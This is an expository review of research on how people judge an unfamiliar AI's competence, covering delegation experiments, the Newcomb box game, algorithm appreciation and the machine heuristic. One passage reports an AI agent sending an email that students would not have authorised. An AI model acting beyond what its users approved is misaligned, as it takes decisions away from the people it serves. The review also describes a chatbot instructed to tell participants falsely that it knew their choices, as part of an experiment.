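# Trust in an AI's competence without knowledge of its performance or training data

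## Trust, reliance and delegation

People often judge an artificial intelligence (AI) system competent and give it work before seeing any evidence of how well it does that work, usually without knowing anything about its training data. Research on this kind of trust predates chatbots. It developed through studies of autopilots, factory controllers and other automation, which supplied most of its vocabulary. Everyday speech uses these terms loosely, so saying that someone "trusts" an AI can mean that they think well of it, follow its suggestions, or leave it to finish a job alone.

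In *Believing vs. Achieving*, Spitzer and Holstein (2026) gave 240 people a task that helps to distinguish these meanings. Each participant saw twelve records from the American Community Survey, a survey of US households. Each record gave a person's age, education, occupation and weekly working hours. Participants could either judge for themselves whether the person earned more or less than $50,000 a year or pass the record to "an AI". Sixty of them were told nothing else about the AI, including how often it was right and which records it had learned from. They also never saw its answers, so they could not judge its accuracy during the task. The AI was a decision tree, a program that sorts cases through a chain of questions, and it classified 77% of unfamiliar records correctly.

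A participant who passes a record on is a delegator, someone who hands a task to the AI instead of doing it themselves, often before seeing any output. Delegators usually have some trust in the AI, meaning that they expect it to do the task well and are willing to depend on it. Reliance is the behavior of following the AI's output or letting it act. Trust also requires something at risk, which in this experiment was the five-penny bonus for each record that came out right.

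In 2004, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* distinguished trust from reliance in a way that still organises much of the field. It defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. It placed trust in a sequence taken from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions may lead to behaviour. A delegator might believe that computers are good with statistics, trust the AI with the record for that reason, intend to pass it on, and then do so. Any of these steps can fail to lead to the next, for example because an operator lacks the time to switch the machine on, or trusts it but has more confidence in manual control. Lee and See cite research in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to leave the automated aids unused. Answers to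 a questionnaire about trust are therefore weak evidence of what people will do.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes competence trust, the belief that an assistant has the skills for the job, from alignment trust, the belief that the assistant or its developers have the right motives towards the user. The income task is almost entirely a matter of competence trust, because a decision tree has no motives of its own.

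Some philosophers object to using the word "trust" for AI. On the view that Gabriel and colleagues summarise, machines have no motives or commitments, so people can only rely on them, which means predicting their behaviour from their past performance. In the income task, the delegator has no past performance to go on, so passing the record to the AI counts as neither trust nor reliance in the philosophers' sense, yet people do it. Psychologists use "trust" more loosely, in a way that covers this case. Gabriel and colleagues also point out that the need for trust shrinks as evidence accumulates, which implies that the need is greatest when there is no evidence.

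Delegation also differs from taking advice. In decision support, the AI offers an answer, and the person can judge whether it seems plausible before accepting or rejecting it. A delegator in the income task commits without seeing an answer. When the AI can act in the world, delegation also raises the question of whether it should have acted at all. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files and send messages, for five everyday tasks. Students trusted the agent least, at 3.10 on a five-point scale, in the task where it drafted and sent an email to a professor. They also most wanted it to ask first in that task, at 4.65. Some students regretted delegating even when they rated the output a success, because the agent had done something they would not have authorised. The sample was small and came from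 one university, but advice would be unlikely to provoke this complaint, because it leaves the final step to the person.

### What trust can rest on

Lee and See sorted the information behind trust in automation into three bases. Performance is what the automation does, including its current and past reliability and its ability at the task. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the current use is one they intended.

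The sixty uninformed participants have no knowledge of the program's performance on which to base their trust. They have no knowledge of its process either, since they do not know what kind of program they are dealing with. Lee and See were writing mostly about industrial controllers and cockpit systems, but training data also belong under process because they largely determine which rules a learning system applies.

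Purpose is the exception, because participants can infer it from the setup. The AI is offered as an alternative to their own judgement on a particular task, so it is natural to infer that it was built for that task. Lee and See describe much the same situation, in which there may be little history of performance early on but a clear statement of purpose, and trust can start from that statement. In one experiment they review, operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with a high level of trust based on purpose. In another, people thought better of the content on a television set that showed only news than of the content on a general one.

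A person can infer an AI's method and performance from its purpose. If the AI is there to sort incomes, it presumably has a sensible method, and so is presumably right most of the time. Lee and See accept that people make such inferences and don't object to them as such, but they worry that trust with a single basis tends to be volatile. They make a similar point about trust based on membership of a category, which can collapse when the category turns out to be the wrong one. People trust an engineer they have never met because engineers are educated and regulated. Little comparable is required for a system to be called "AI", a term that covers both a four-variable decision tree and the largest language models. In the income task, nothing could weaken the inference, because no answers came back.

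The other standard account starts from the person. Hoff and Bashir, in a 2015 review that covered 127 studies, arranged the influences on trust in three layers:

- Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. *Trust in automated vehicles* describes it as a stable trait that exists before any contact with the system and varies with age, gender, culture and personality.
- Situational trust depends on the occasion. The type of system and the difficulty of the task matter, and so do the person's mood and self-confidence.
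- Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system. *Trust Calibration in IDEs* (2024), which applies the model to AI help in programmers' editing software, sets out its two parts. Initial learned trust precedes use and draws on experience with similar systems, the reputation of the brand and technical understanding. Dynamic learned trust forms during use.

Without feedback, the dynamic part of learned trust is missing. The initial part is nearly missing too, because the AI in the income task has no brand or documentation. Participants can draw only on their experience of other things called AI, which in 2026 probably means chatbots. Dispositional and situational trust are undiminished, since participants still have a general attitude to machines and some sense of how hard the records look.

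When people don't know how an AI performs, their trust depends more on their own disposition. Performance seems to matter a great deal when people can observe it. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* cites a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, in which factors related to a robot and its performance were more strongly associated with trust than factors related to the human or the environment. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that, before any feedback, people with a greater propensity to trust automation expected the AI to be more accurate, with a regression coefficient of 8.43 points on a scale from 0 to 100. That difference reflects the people guessing and gives no information about the AI.

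### What a track record and the training data would add

A track record is evidence of how often an AI has been right on a given kind of task, so people deciding whether to delegate can compare its success rate with their own. Someone who classifies 70 out of 100 items correctly would have about seven more classified correctly by an AI that gets 77 right, and ten fewer by an AI that gets 60 right. Without a track record, they cannot tell which of these AIs they are using.

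The delegator learns from the training data where that accuracy is likely to hold. Spitzer and Holstein split their survey records at random, trained the decision tree on 70% of them and measured its accuracy on the other 30%. The 77% accuracy therefore applies to records from the same pool. It may not hold for German wages, or for American wages twenty years later, when $50,000 marks a different place in the income distribution. An average also does not show which kinds of records the tree gets wrong. If the training records had included thousands of office workers and a handful of trawlermen, a delegator who knew this would have a reason not to delegate the trawlermen's records, even if the overall accuracy were excellent.

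Knowing an AI's performance and knowing its training data each help a delegator avoid misreading the other. If an AI earned its score on the same cases it learned from, the score may overstate how well it will do on new ones, because a program can store the answers to its training cases without learning anything that applies to other cases. A delegator needs to know something about the training data to rule this out. Conversely, a full description of the data doesn't show whether the program learned anything useful from them. If only one of the two were available, the track record would usually be the better choice, provided that the new cases closely resemble the ones behind the score. The less similar the new cases are, the more the training data matter.

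### Unfounded trust and mistaken trust

Trust is unfounded when the person has no evidence about how this AI performs on this task, and mistaken when the person's expectation of the AI is wrong. The two are easy to confuse because stories about misplaced faith in machines tend to involve both. The table covers four imaginary delegators and an AI that is right on 77% of records, as the decision tree was.

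| | The delegator's belief is correct | The delegator's belief is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence about this AI on this task** | Has seen the AI classify 200 records, 154 of them correctly, and expects it to be right about 77% of the time | Has seen the AI classify ten records, all correctly, and expects it to be right almost every time |
| **No such evidence** | Has seen no results, guesses that an AI would get about three records in four right, and happens to be close | Has seen no results and assumes that an AI would get 95% of records right |

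The delegator who saw ten correct answers happened to see an unrepresentative sample and judged the AI a little too soon. An AI with 77% accuracy will get ten randomly chosen records in a row right about one time in fourteen, and a longer run would soon correct the impression. The lucky guesser's expectation is accurate, but it isn't based on any evidence about the AI. If the decision tree were replaced with a program that is right 55% of the time, and the screen looked the same, this person would still expect three in four answers to be right. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between more and less capable automation. A person without evidence has no resolution among AIs that look alike, however accurate any single guess turns out to be.

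According to *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025), people can base their trust on adequate expectations only if they have assessed the system's trustworthiness accurately. Someone who guesses correctly meets that condition, and that may be all that matters for the outcome of a single task. An experiment that compares the accuracy people expect of an AI with its real accuracy can show whether they are mistaken, but a close match would not establish that their trust is well founded, because they may have guessed.

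Calling this trust "unfounded" is not meant as an accusation, since a person who has watched other AI systems do difficult things well has some reason to expect competence from an unfamiliar one. But that reason concerns AI in general, and it is hard to say how far it extends to a particular program sorting particular records. People can also trust an AI too little. A delegator who assumes, without evidence, that the AI does no better than a coin toss will not delegate records that the AI would have handled better. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust.

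Automation bias and calibrated reliance describe how people act on these beliefs. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, and so to miss errors or commit them. Calibrated reliance is reliance on the AI to the degree, and in the cases, that its real competence warrants. In the income task, that would mean delegating the records that the AI is more likely than the delegator to get right and keeping the others. To do this, participants needed some idea of both their own ability and the AI's, but the sixty who knew nothing about the AI had, at best, some idea of their own.

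## How capable people assume an AI is when told nothing

To find out what people assume about an unfamiliar AI, an experimenter has to withhold its accuracy and then either ask people to estimate it or observe a choice that depends on their estimate. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) used both methods in four online studies with 1,305 participants. The studies turned Newcomb's paradox, a philosophical puzzle about a predictor that has already foreseen a person's decision, into a game for a few dollars.

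The participant can take two boxes, A and B, or Box B alone. Box A always holds $1. According to the instructions, an AI system has already predicted the participant's choice. Box B holds $3 if the AI predicted Box B alone and is empty if it predicted both boxes. The participant's choice cannot change the contents. The instructions give no figure for the AI's accuracy, and the participant does not see the prediction until after choosing.

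Taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking only Box B, whether Box B holds $3 or nothing. A person might still take only Box B if they treat their choice as a sign of what the AI predicted. They would then expect people who take only Box B to mostly get $3 and people who take both to mostly get $1. Naito and Shirado call this evidential reasoning and do not regard it as irrational. It only makes sense for someone who thinks the AI can predict them.

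People may also give up the dollar because they like a gamble or have misunderstood the rules, so a control group played with the same boxes and payoffs but a random device in place of the AI. In Study 1, 41 of 100 participants took only Box B when an AI had supposedly predicted their choice, against 26 of 100 when a picker wheel had set the contents. The difference was wider in Study 2, which had 601 participants. When the instructions only mentioned an "AI system", 45.0% gave up the dollar, against 15.3% with a random generator. Another group first exchanged eight messages with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was instructed to profile their personality and then announce that it knew what they would do. The chat made no difference, with 42.0% of this group giving up the dollar.

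According to the paper's summary, over 40% of participants treated the AI as an authority on their behaviour. That figure is too high, because 15 to 26% made the same choice when nothing was predicting their behaviour. The AI label accounts for the remaining 15 to 30 percentage points.

None of the studies used real predictions. In Study 1, the software always "predicted" that people would take Box B alone, so it was right about the 41 who did and wrong about the other 59.

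### The accuracy people had in mind

In Study 2, after choosing but before learning what was in Box B, participants also imagined playing the game 100 times from scratch and estimated how often the AI would predict the choice they had made. This directly measures the accuracy people expect of an AI before seeing any of its results. The average estimate was 62.1% without the chatbot conversation and 62.9% with it. Someone with no idea might leave the slider near the middle, so the random-device groups provide a useful comparison. They averaged 50.4% and 49.7%, which is correct for a random device. Calling the device an AI therefore raised estimates by about 12 percentage points.

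People who took one box and people who took both held similar beliefs about the AI's accuracy, so the belief alone does not explain the choice. The payoffs also support this conclusion. For a person who reasons evidentially and expects the AI to be right with probability *p*, Box B alone is worth 3*p* dollars on average and both boxes are worth 1 + 3(1 − *p*), so taking both is better when *p* is below two thirds. At the average belief of 62%, Box B alone is worth $1.86 and both boxes are worth $2.14, so a person with that belief should take both boxes whichever way they reason.

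The people who gave up the dollar must therefore have included some whose belief was well above the average, some who never did this calculation, or both. Participants' written explanations suggest both. One assumed that the AI was "highly accurate" and concluded that committing to Box B was the only way to get the most money. Others expected the AI to predict a cautious choice and tried to do the opposite. This is a mistake under these rules, because Box B is empty if the AI predicts both boxes, so taking it alone pays nothing.

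Naito and Shirado suggest that mentioning an AI makes people more inclined to treat their own choice as evidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, their statistical model estimated this inclination at 0.68 with the AI and 0.44 with the random device, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish a difference. The 62% is therefore the better measure of assumed competence, and the box choices show that people can act on an assumption of competence in ways that the assumed level does not justify. Unfamiliarity with AI probably does not explain these choices, since participants who scored higher on AI literacy were more likely to give up the dollar.

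In Study 4, 201 participants played five rounds and saw the result of each. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so Box B was always empty. Anyone who took only Box B earned nothing and could see that the prediction had been wrong. The share who took only Box B fell over the rounds but was still 30.6% in the last, twice the rate with a random device in Study 2. For the other half, the AI always predicted that they would take only Box B, and the share who did so hardly changed.

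Participants in Study 4 believed, on average, that the AI was 57.6% accurate. Naito and Shirado describe this average as stable over the five rounds, but their regression shows opposite trends in the two groups. Belief rose by about one point a round in the group where the AI always predicted both boxes, and its predictions became more accurate there as more people took both boxes. Belief fell by about 1.3 points a round in the other group, where the AI was right only about half the time. Both groups moved towards the AI's actual success rate, but only by four or five points over the five rounds.

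### Ratings of an unseen program

The income task from Spitzer and Holstein is closer to ordinary work than the box game, in which the AI is supposed to predict the participant. The sixty participants who knew nothing about the decision tree were one of the task's four groups. The second group saw charts of how age, education, occupation and working hours related to income in the data, the third saw charts of how accurate the AI was across those four features, and the fourth saw both sets. No group received feedback on any record.

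Participants rated the AI in two ways. Before the task, but after seeing any charts they were shown, they gave a general rating by marking their agreement with three statements on a seven-point scale, such as "The AI has the required skills for the task." Then, for each record, they used a 0 to 100% slider to rate how well suited the AI was to it. General ratings averaged 65 to 72% across the groups. The article reports record-by-record ratings of 68 to 75%, but its other results imply 75 to 80%. For the uninformed group, the regression predicts a record rating of 0.442 plus 0.470 times the general rating, and the article reports an average gap of 0.098 between the two ratings. Both results can hold only if the general rating was about 65% and the record rating about 75%.

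The same calculation gives the ratings for the other groups in the table. The last column comes from a separate regression on delegation.

| Charts shown | General rating of the AI | Rating on single records | Gap in points | Records delegated by a typical participant with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 75% | 9.8 | 14% |
| Income data | 72% | 78% | 6.5 | 6% |
| AI accuracy | 72% | 75% | 3.0 | 31% |
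| Both | 71% | 80% | 8.5 | 15% |

When uninformed participants looked at specific records, they rated the AI about ten points higher than they had earlier. Spitzer and Holstein call this gap "AI optimism" and write that participants overestimated the AI, but a change in ratings can't show that without a comparison to the AI's performance. The AI's actual accuracy was 77%, so an average rating of 75% is, if anything, slightly low. Even this comparison is loose, because a person who calls the AI "75% suited" to a record may not mean that it has a 75% chance of being right.

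The two ratings also use different scales. An average answer of 4.9 out of 7 becomes 65% if the lowest point counts as zero and 70% if it is divided by seven, so the choice of conversion could account for about half the gap. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because participants rated their own ability on the same two scales and those ratings showed no significant gap in any group. People seem to think more highly of the AI when they have an actual record in front of them. Spitzer and Holstein suggest that a concrete case looks more solvable than a task described in general terms.

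In the group that saw only the AI's accuracy, the gap shrank to 3.0 points, too small to distinguish from zero. It shrank because the general rating was higher than in the uninformed group, at 72% instead of 65%, while the record ratings were the same, at about 75%. People who had seen evidence of a fairly accurate program thought better of it from the start. The article describes this as eliminating the optimism bias, although the charts did not bring the record ratings down.

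The result may also be unreliable. The group that saw both sets of charts had the same information about the AI's accuracy, yet its gap was 8.5 points. The difference between 8.5 and 3.0 is less than twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

Uninformed participants were more clearly wrong about themselves. Their ratings of their own suitability, calculated the same way, also averaged about 75%. But participants in a pre-test classified only 57% of records correctly from the same four facts, according to *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of what appear to be the same 240 people. If the main sample performed similarly, the uninformed group thought they were about as good as the AI when the AI was about 20 points better.

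Participants rated the AI highly but did not delegate to it much. The regression estimates a 14% chance of delegating (log-odds of −1.810) for an uninformed participant with average habits and no gap between ratings, on an average record. Seeing the AI's accuracy adds 1.032 to the log-odds, which raises the chance to 31%.

The difference is smaller in the raw counts. Spitzer and colleagues found that the group shown the AI's accuracy delegated eight percentage points more of the records than the uninformed group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model's estimate is for a person in the middle of the range, whereas the raw average also includes people who delegated nearly everything or nearly nothing. On either measure, showing people the AI's accuracy probably increased delegation somewhat, but only the model supports a claim that it doubled delegation.

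### AI compared with human advisers

A rating of 62% or 75% does not show whether people expect more of an AI than of a person. The best-known evidence on this is older than today's chatbots. In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore asked people to make an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise their answer. Everyone in an experiment received the same advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants saw no track record for either source.

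Logg and colleagues measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Giving advice a weight of 0% means ignoring it, and 100% means adopting it completely. In the first experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph and received the advice "163 pounds", one pound below the true figure. They gave the advice a weight of 45% when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people. Someone who first guessed 183 pounds would therefore have moved to 174 pounds if they thought the advice came from an algorithm and to 177 if they thought it came from other people.

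The difference also appeared in forecasts of song rankings (37% against 21%) and in guesses about whom a stranger would find attractive (38% against 26%). The second result is surprising, because one might expect people to trust other people about attraction. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result, and on average the researchers expected participants to give more weight to the human advice. In another experiment, 39 of 52 participants who could choose their adviser chose the algorithm over another participant.

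The effect is easy to exaggerate. A person who receives advice from one randomly chosen individual should usually average it with their own estimate, giving the advice a weight of 50%. The advice in the photograph experiment averaged the guesses of 415 people, so it deserved more weight than that. Participants discounted advice from both sources, but discounted the algorithm's less. The preference also weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

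Other research has found the opposite preference, known as algorithm aversion. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) calls the evidence mixed and lists studies that found aversion, appreciation or neither. The findings differ partly because some participants had seen the algorithm perform and others had not. The most cited study of aversion, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in 2015, found that people turned away from an algorithm after watching it make mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in that study who had seen no performance chose the algorithm more often than a human judgement. The two papers agree on what people assume before they have seen any record of performance.

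Aversion to algorithms after seeing them make errors is proving hard to reproduce. In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues wanted to test whether combining human and algorithmic advice would reduce this aversion. In two preregistered studies, they showed participants that the algorithm was good but imperfect, which should have produced aversion, but they found none. Participants again gave identical advice more weight when they believed an algorithm had at least partly generated it.

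In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered reasoning questions, discussed five of them with an adviser and then answered again. Participants tended to rely heavily on chatbot advisers in the first conversations, before they had any record to judge by, and relied on them less only when they saw evidence of errors. These early conversations concerned questions that participants had answered with high confidence, so they were giving up answers they felt sure of.

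In the experiment that compared advisers, participants trusted the AI 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. Neither figure measures only what participants assumed at the start, because they learned the correct answer after each conversation. The AI also argued for its answers, and Jones and colleagues found that conversations persuaded people much more than a bare statement of the answer. Some of the 83% therefore reflects good, or at least fluent, arguments rather than an assumption of competence.

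One result goes the other way. In Study 3, Naito and Shirado gave 303 people written scenarios modelled on the box game. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer the participant a job, based on a prediction of whether they will go to interviews elsewhere. The participant then chooses whether to decline another company's interview, though declining can no longer affect the first company's decision. Across three such scenarios, people gave up the sure benefit (here, the other interview) in 10.6% of cases with no prediction, 26.7% when an AI had made one and 36.6% when a human expert had.

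The reversal is most likely due to the kind of human the AI was compared with. The human advisers in Logg and colleagues' experiments and Jones and colleagues' comparison were other participants, whereas the personnel manager in the job scenario has years of hiring experience. People seem to rate an unknown AI above an unknown layperson and somewhat below an experienced professional. This explanation is tentative because the scenarios were hypothetical and included some information about the AI. The job scenario, for example, mentioned that the AI had analysed historical data on many past candidates.

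### How high the confidence is

These experiments use different scales, and "high confidence" describes some of the results better than others. In the box game, where guessing would be right half the time, 62% is only about a quarter of the way from guessing to certainty. The income ratings, if read as accuracy, are about halfway. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, people gave the algorithm's estimate a weight of 37 to 50%, so on average they never trusted it more than their own. The uninformed participants in the income task likewise rated the AI as equal to themselves. Only the 83% from the chatbot conversations is high by any ordinary standard, and it is the hardest to separate from the effects of persuasion and experience.

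Averages also don't show how much people disagree. An average of 62% could come from a group in which everyone expects 62%, or from one in which most people expect about 50% and a minority expect nearly 100%. The comments in Naito and Shirado's studies suggest that expectations varied widely. Some participants took the AI's accuracy for granted, while others wrote that they did not trust AI at all.

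The typical person in these studies assumes that an unknown AI is moderately competent, which is too generous for some AIs. An average rating of 75% was about right for the decision tree, but an average of 62% was too high for a "predictor" that made no predictions.

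## Where the assumption of competence comes from

People who expect an unfamiliar AI to be right 62% or 75% of the time must be drawing on something they already believed. Psychologists have proposed several sources: a general belief that machines outperform people, an expectation that automation does not make mistakes, associations with the word "AI", and the reputation of a system's maker or of AI as a whole. One person can hold all of these beliefs, but they have different triggers and lead to different predictions about what happens when the AI fails.

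### The machine heuristic

The machine heuristic is the rule of thumb that machines are more accurate, objective or secure than people. Someone who holds it can form a view of a system from a sign that it is a machine, without learning anything else about it.

Sundar and Kim tested this idea with 160 people in *Machine Heuristic* (2019). Each participant booked a flight through a machine or human chat agent, which then asked for a credit card number. Participants also responded to five statements about interacting with machines, which measured how strongly they held the heuristic. On average, people were more willing to give the number to the machine, and participants who held the heuristic strongly accounted for the difference. They were more willing than other participants to give their number to a machine but no more willing to give it to a human, so a general tendency to trust does not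 explain the result.

In Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, Sundar suggests that people think machines do not gossip or plan to misuse their data. That is closer to trust in a machine's motives than in its competence. The experiment did not measure whether participants believed the machine was accurate, and they reported only whether they intended to provide their credit card number.

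People differ in whether they assume a machine will be competent. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, studied these assumptions in content moderation, the work of deciding which online posts to remove. They distinguished between the belief that machines are more accurate and precise than people (the positive machine heuristic) and the belief that machines cannot make nuanced, subjective judgements (the negative machine heuristic). Political ideology, fear of AI and trust in other humans all helped to predict which heuristic a person would apply. People who distrusted other humans tended to think better of machines, so some of the confidence in AI may reflect a low opinion of the people who would otherwise do the job.

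Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined both rules in *When an AI Says It Is False*, an experiment with 291 US adults. A human or an AI fact-checker flagged misinformation by checking the evidence, by looking for typical features of fake news, or without revealing its method. Both rules predicted how much people trusted the fact-checker. Participants understood the evidence-based method better than the feature-based one, but it was also more likely to remind them that an algorithm lacks human judgement, perhaps because weighing evidence seems like a human task.

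If one belief raises trust and the other lowers it, as their content suggests, the two can offset each other. An experiment that compares only average trust in an AI and in a human might then find no difference, even though the label "AI" changed many participants' trust.

In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) showed 233 people a short factual claim, accurate or inaccurate, on the profile of a human journalist or an AI news bot. On average, the type of source made no significant difference to ratings of credibility, objectivity, bias or accuracy. In an analysis they added afterwards, they found a difference only among people who strongly endorsed the machine heuristic. Across the whole sample, people who endorsed the heuristic more strongly also gave higher ratings of credibility and accuracy. Since half the participants were rating a human journalist, the questionnaire on the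 heuristic may partly measure a readiness to believe what one reads.

The clearest evidence for the negative heuristic comes from medical advice. In two studies with 2,280 participants, *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* presented identical advice as the work of an AI, a physician, or a physician assisted by AI. Participants rated the advice less reliable and less empathetic whenever AI was said to be involved, even alongside a physician, so the absence of a doctor cannot be the only reason. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* describes a similar preference in another experiment, although how intuitive the advice seemed mattered more than who gave it.

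The negative heuristic does not explain why participants in experiments by Logg and colleagues preferred an algorithm's opinion over other people's when the subject was romantic attraction. Whether the human advisers are lay people or professionals may matter more than whether the task seems to call for a human touch.

### The expectation of perfect automation

Research on cockpits and other automated equipment suggests that people hold a stronger belief, that a machine that works at all will work every time. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) calls this the perfect automation schema. A schema is a ready-made set of expectations about a kind of thing. People think of automation as less variable than humans, so they start by assuming it is perfect and lose trust quickly after any error.

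A numerical example shows why trust in a machine should fall sharply after one error. Suppose someone sees a 90% chance that a machine never errs and a 10% chance that it is right only 60% of the time. They expect it to be right 96% of the time. A single error rules out the first possibility, so their expectation drops to 60%. Suppose they also see a 90% chance that a human expert is right 95% of the time and a 10% chance that the expert is right only 60% of the time. They expect the expert to be right about 92% of the time, nearly the same as the machine. One error lowers that expectation only to about 79%, because even a good expert sometimes makes mistakes.

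Merritt and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (2015). Their questionnaire separated high expectations of automation from all-or-none thinking, the view that a machine either works perfectly or is useless. Participants then used automated aids that made errors. All-or-none thinkers lost more trust afterward, while people with high expectations did not.

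*Perfection Not Required?* (2021) summarises a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people trusted an automated system less after seeing it make errors, unless they learned why it might make them. A person who knows the reason need not conclude that the system is broken. But the explanations also made people rely on the system more when this was unwarranted.

Other evidence for the schema is weaker than it looks. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) cites a pilot who thought pilots would probably turn off an automatic system for avoiding collisions with the ground after one mistake. That is one person's prediction, and pilots might turn off a system that can take over the controls even if they never expected it to be perfect. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) cites several experiments in which failures changed trust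 more than successes did, but anyone who expects mostly correct answers should react this way. Someone who expects 75% of answers to be correct and averages in each new result will lower their estimate three times as much after an error as they raise it after a success, because 75% is three times as far from 0% as from 100%.

*The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes a more telling pattern, in which people lose confidence in algorithms faster than in humans after the same mistakes. The schema predicts this, but researchers have had difficulty reproducing algorithm aversion in recent experiments, which counts against the schema.

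The schema also fits poorly with average expectations of 62% or 75% for an unknown AI, and with the small changes in belief that Naito and Shirado found over repeated rounds of the box game. A minority may still hold the schema. It may apply better to alarms and autopilots, which do one thing repeatedly, than to systems whose tasks have no obvious mechanical solution.

### Expecting help from an AI that does nothing

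Researchers can measure what people expect from AI by telling them that an AI will help them, then providing no help. The method comes from medicine, where a placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient. Because the sham AI does nothing, any effect it has on people cannot come from its usefulness. The experiments measure both what people believe about the AI and how well people perform, and these results need to be considered separately.

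In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) had people unscramble letters to form words. In their second experiment, 75 people whose data passed the checks attempted 40 puzzles with a supposed AI and 40 without. The researchers told them the AI would read their stress from a webcam and adjust the difficulty to help them do their best, but nothing adjusted it. Participants expected to solve about three more puzzles with the AI, but solved the same share either way.

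Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, then tried to counter this expectation with a negative description of the AI. Their 64 participants identified letters that flashed on a screen, once with a sham AI supposedly switched on and once with it off. About half read that the system was reliable and had improved earlier users' performance. The others read that it was unreliable and risky, and that it had worsened performance and increased stress. Both groups expected to do better with the AI on.

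von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, used an ordinary office mouse, which 28 students used to click on targets. "AI washing" means exaggerating how much AI a product contains. In one condition, the supposed AI smoothed jerky movements, and in another it adjusted the cursor using signals from a sensor on the other hand. The more elaborate story did not raise expectations any further.

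| Experiment | Expected with sham AI | Expected without | Actual with sham AI | Actual without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, second experiment: puzzles solved out of 40 | 24.4 | 21.1 | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| Kloft and colleagues: letters correct out of 200 | 142 | 130 | 180 | 179 |
| von Felten and colleagues: expectation out of 7; actual speed and accuracy combined, in bits per second | 5.6 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 5.5 |

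The expected scores from Kloft and colleagues are averages of the estimates participants made before and after the task. The actual scores for the first two papers are the reported percentages converted into numbers of items.

People expected the AI to help, but they did not overestimate their scores overall. In the puzzle experiment, their average estimate was almost exactly right with the AI and about three puzzles too low without it. In the letter task, participants underestimated themselves in both conditions. Their mistake was to credit the AI with a benefit, which people can do even when they predict their score accurately. That mistake would still lead someone to the wrong decision about whether to pay for the system.

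The mouse experiment probably exaggerates the difference. Participants knew about all three versions when they rated how they would do with each one "compared to the other configurations". Rating the two supposedly improved versions highly therefore almost required rating the plain one low.

Kloft and colleagues also ran an online study that helps explain why the negative description failed. All 90 participants whose data they analysed read the discouraging text, but only 46 had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. The other 44 expected about 20 more correct answers with the AI than without it. Among the 46 who had to understand the text, the difference was about three, too small to distinguish from zero. Inattention therefore explains part of the description's apparent failure, but not all of it, since even the people who passed the check expected to be faster with the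 AI and to do slightly better overall.

People may assume an AI is competent because of what they believe about AI in general. The paper's title quotes the remark "I have no doubt this one will do the same". The speaker took the success of other AI systems as evidence about a system that the experimenters had just described as harmful.

It is less clear whether the word "AI" itself produces the expectation. In the first experiment by Kosch and colleagues, which kept data from 255 people, one group read a description of the webcam system that mentioned a neural network, and another read about a simple rule that gave easier puzzles after mistakes and harder ones after correct answers. Reading about the simple rule clearly raised expectations, but reading about the neural network did not. A plausible promise of help may therefore be enough to raise them. None of the three papers compares an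 "AI" with an otherwise identical aid under a plainer name.

Believing in the AI had little effect on people's own performance. Neither Kosch and colleagues nor von Felten and colleagues found an average improvement. Participants in the letter task responded about 7 milliseconds faster with the sham AI and were correct 0.7 percentage points more often. Kloft and colleagues attribute this to participants gathering information faster, but the effect was just as large in people who later said they had not believed in the system, which makes it harder to explain by belief.

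In the puzzle experiment, people who expected a larger benefit from the AI did relatively better with it. Their expectations may have helped them, but practice could also explain the correlation. People who did the AI puzzles second had already practiced, so they had reason to expect a better score and were more likely to get one.

### The word "AI" and its alternatives

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), Langer and colleagues isolated the effect of the name by describing the same decision-making systems using ten different terms, with 397 people in one study and 622 in another. According to a summary by von Felten and colleagues, people judged a system more complex and more competent when it was called "artificial intelligence" than when it was called by a term such as "computer". In some settings, however, "AI" lowered trust and perceived fairness. Tech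 Monitor reported that "statistical model" was the most trusted term, although the task affected people's judgements more than the name did.

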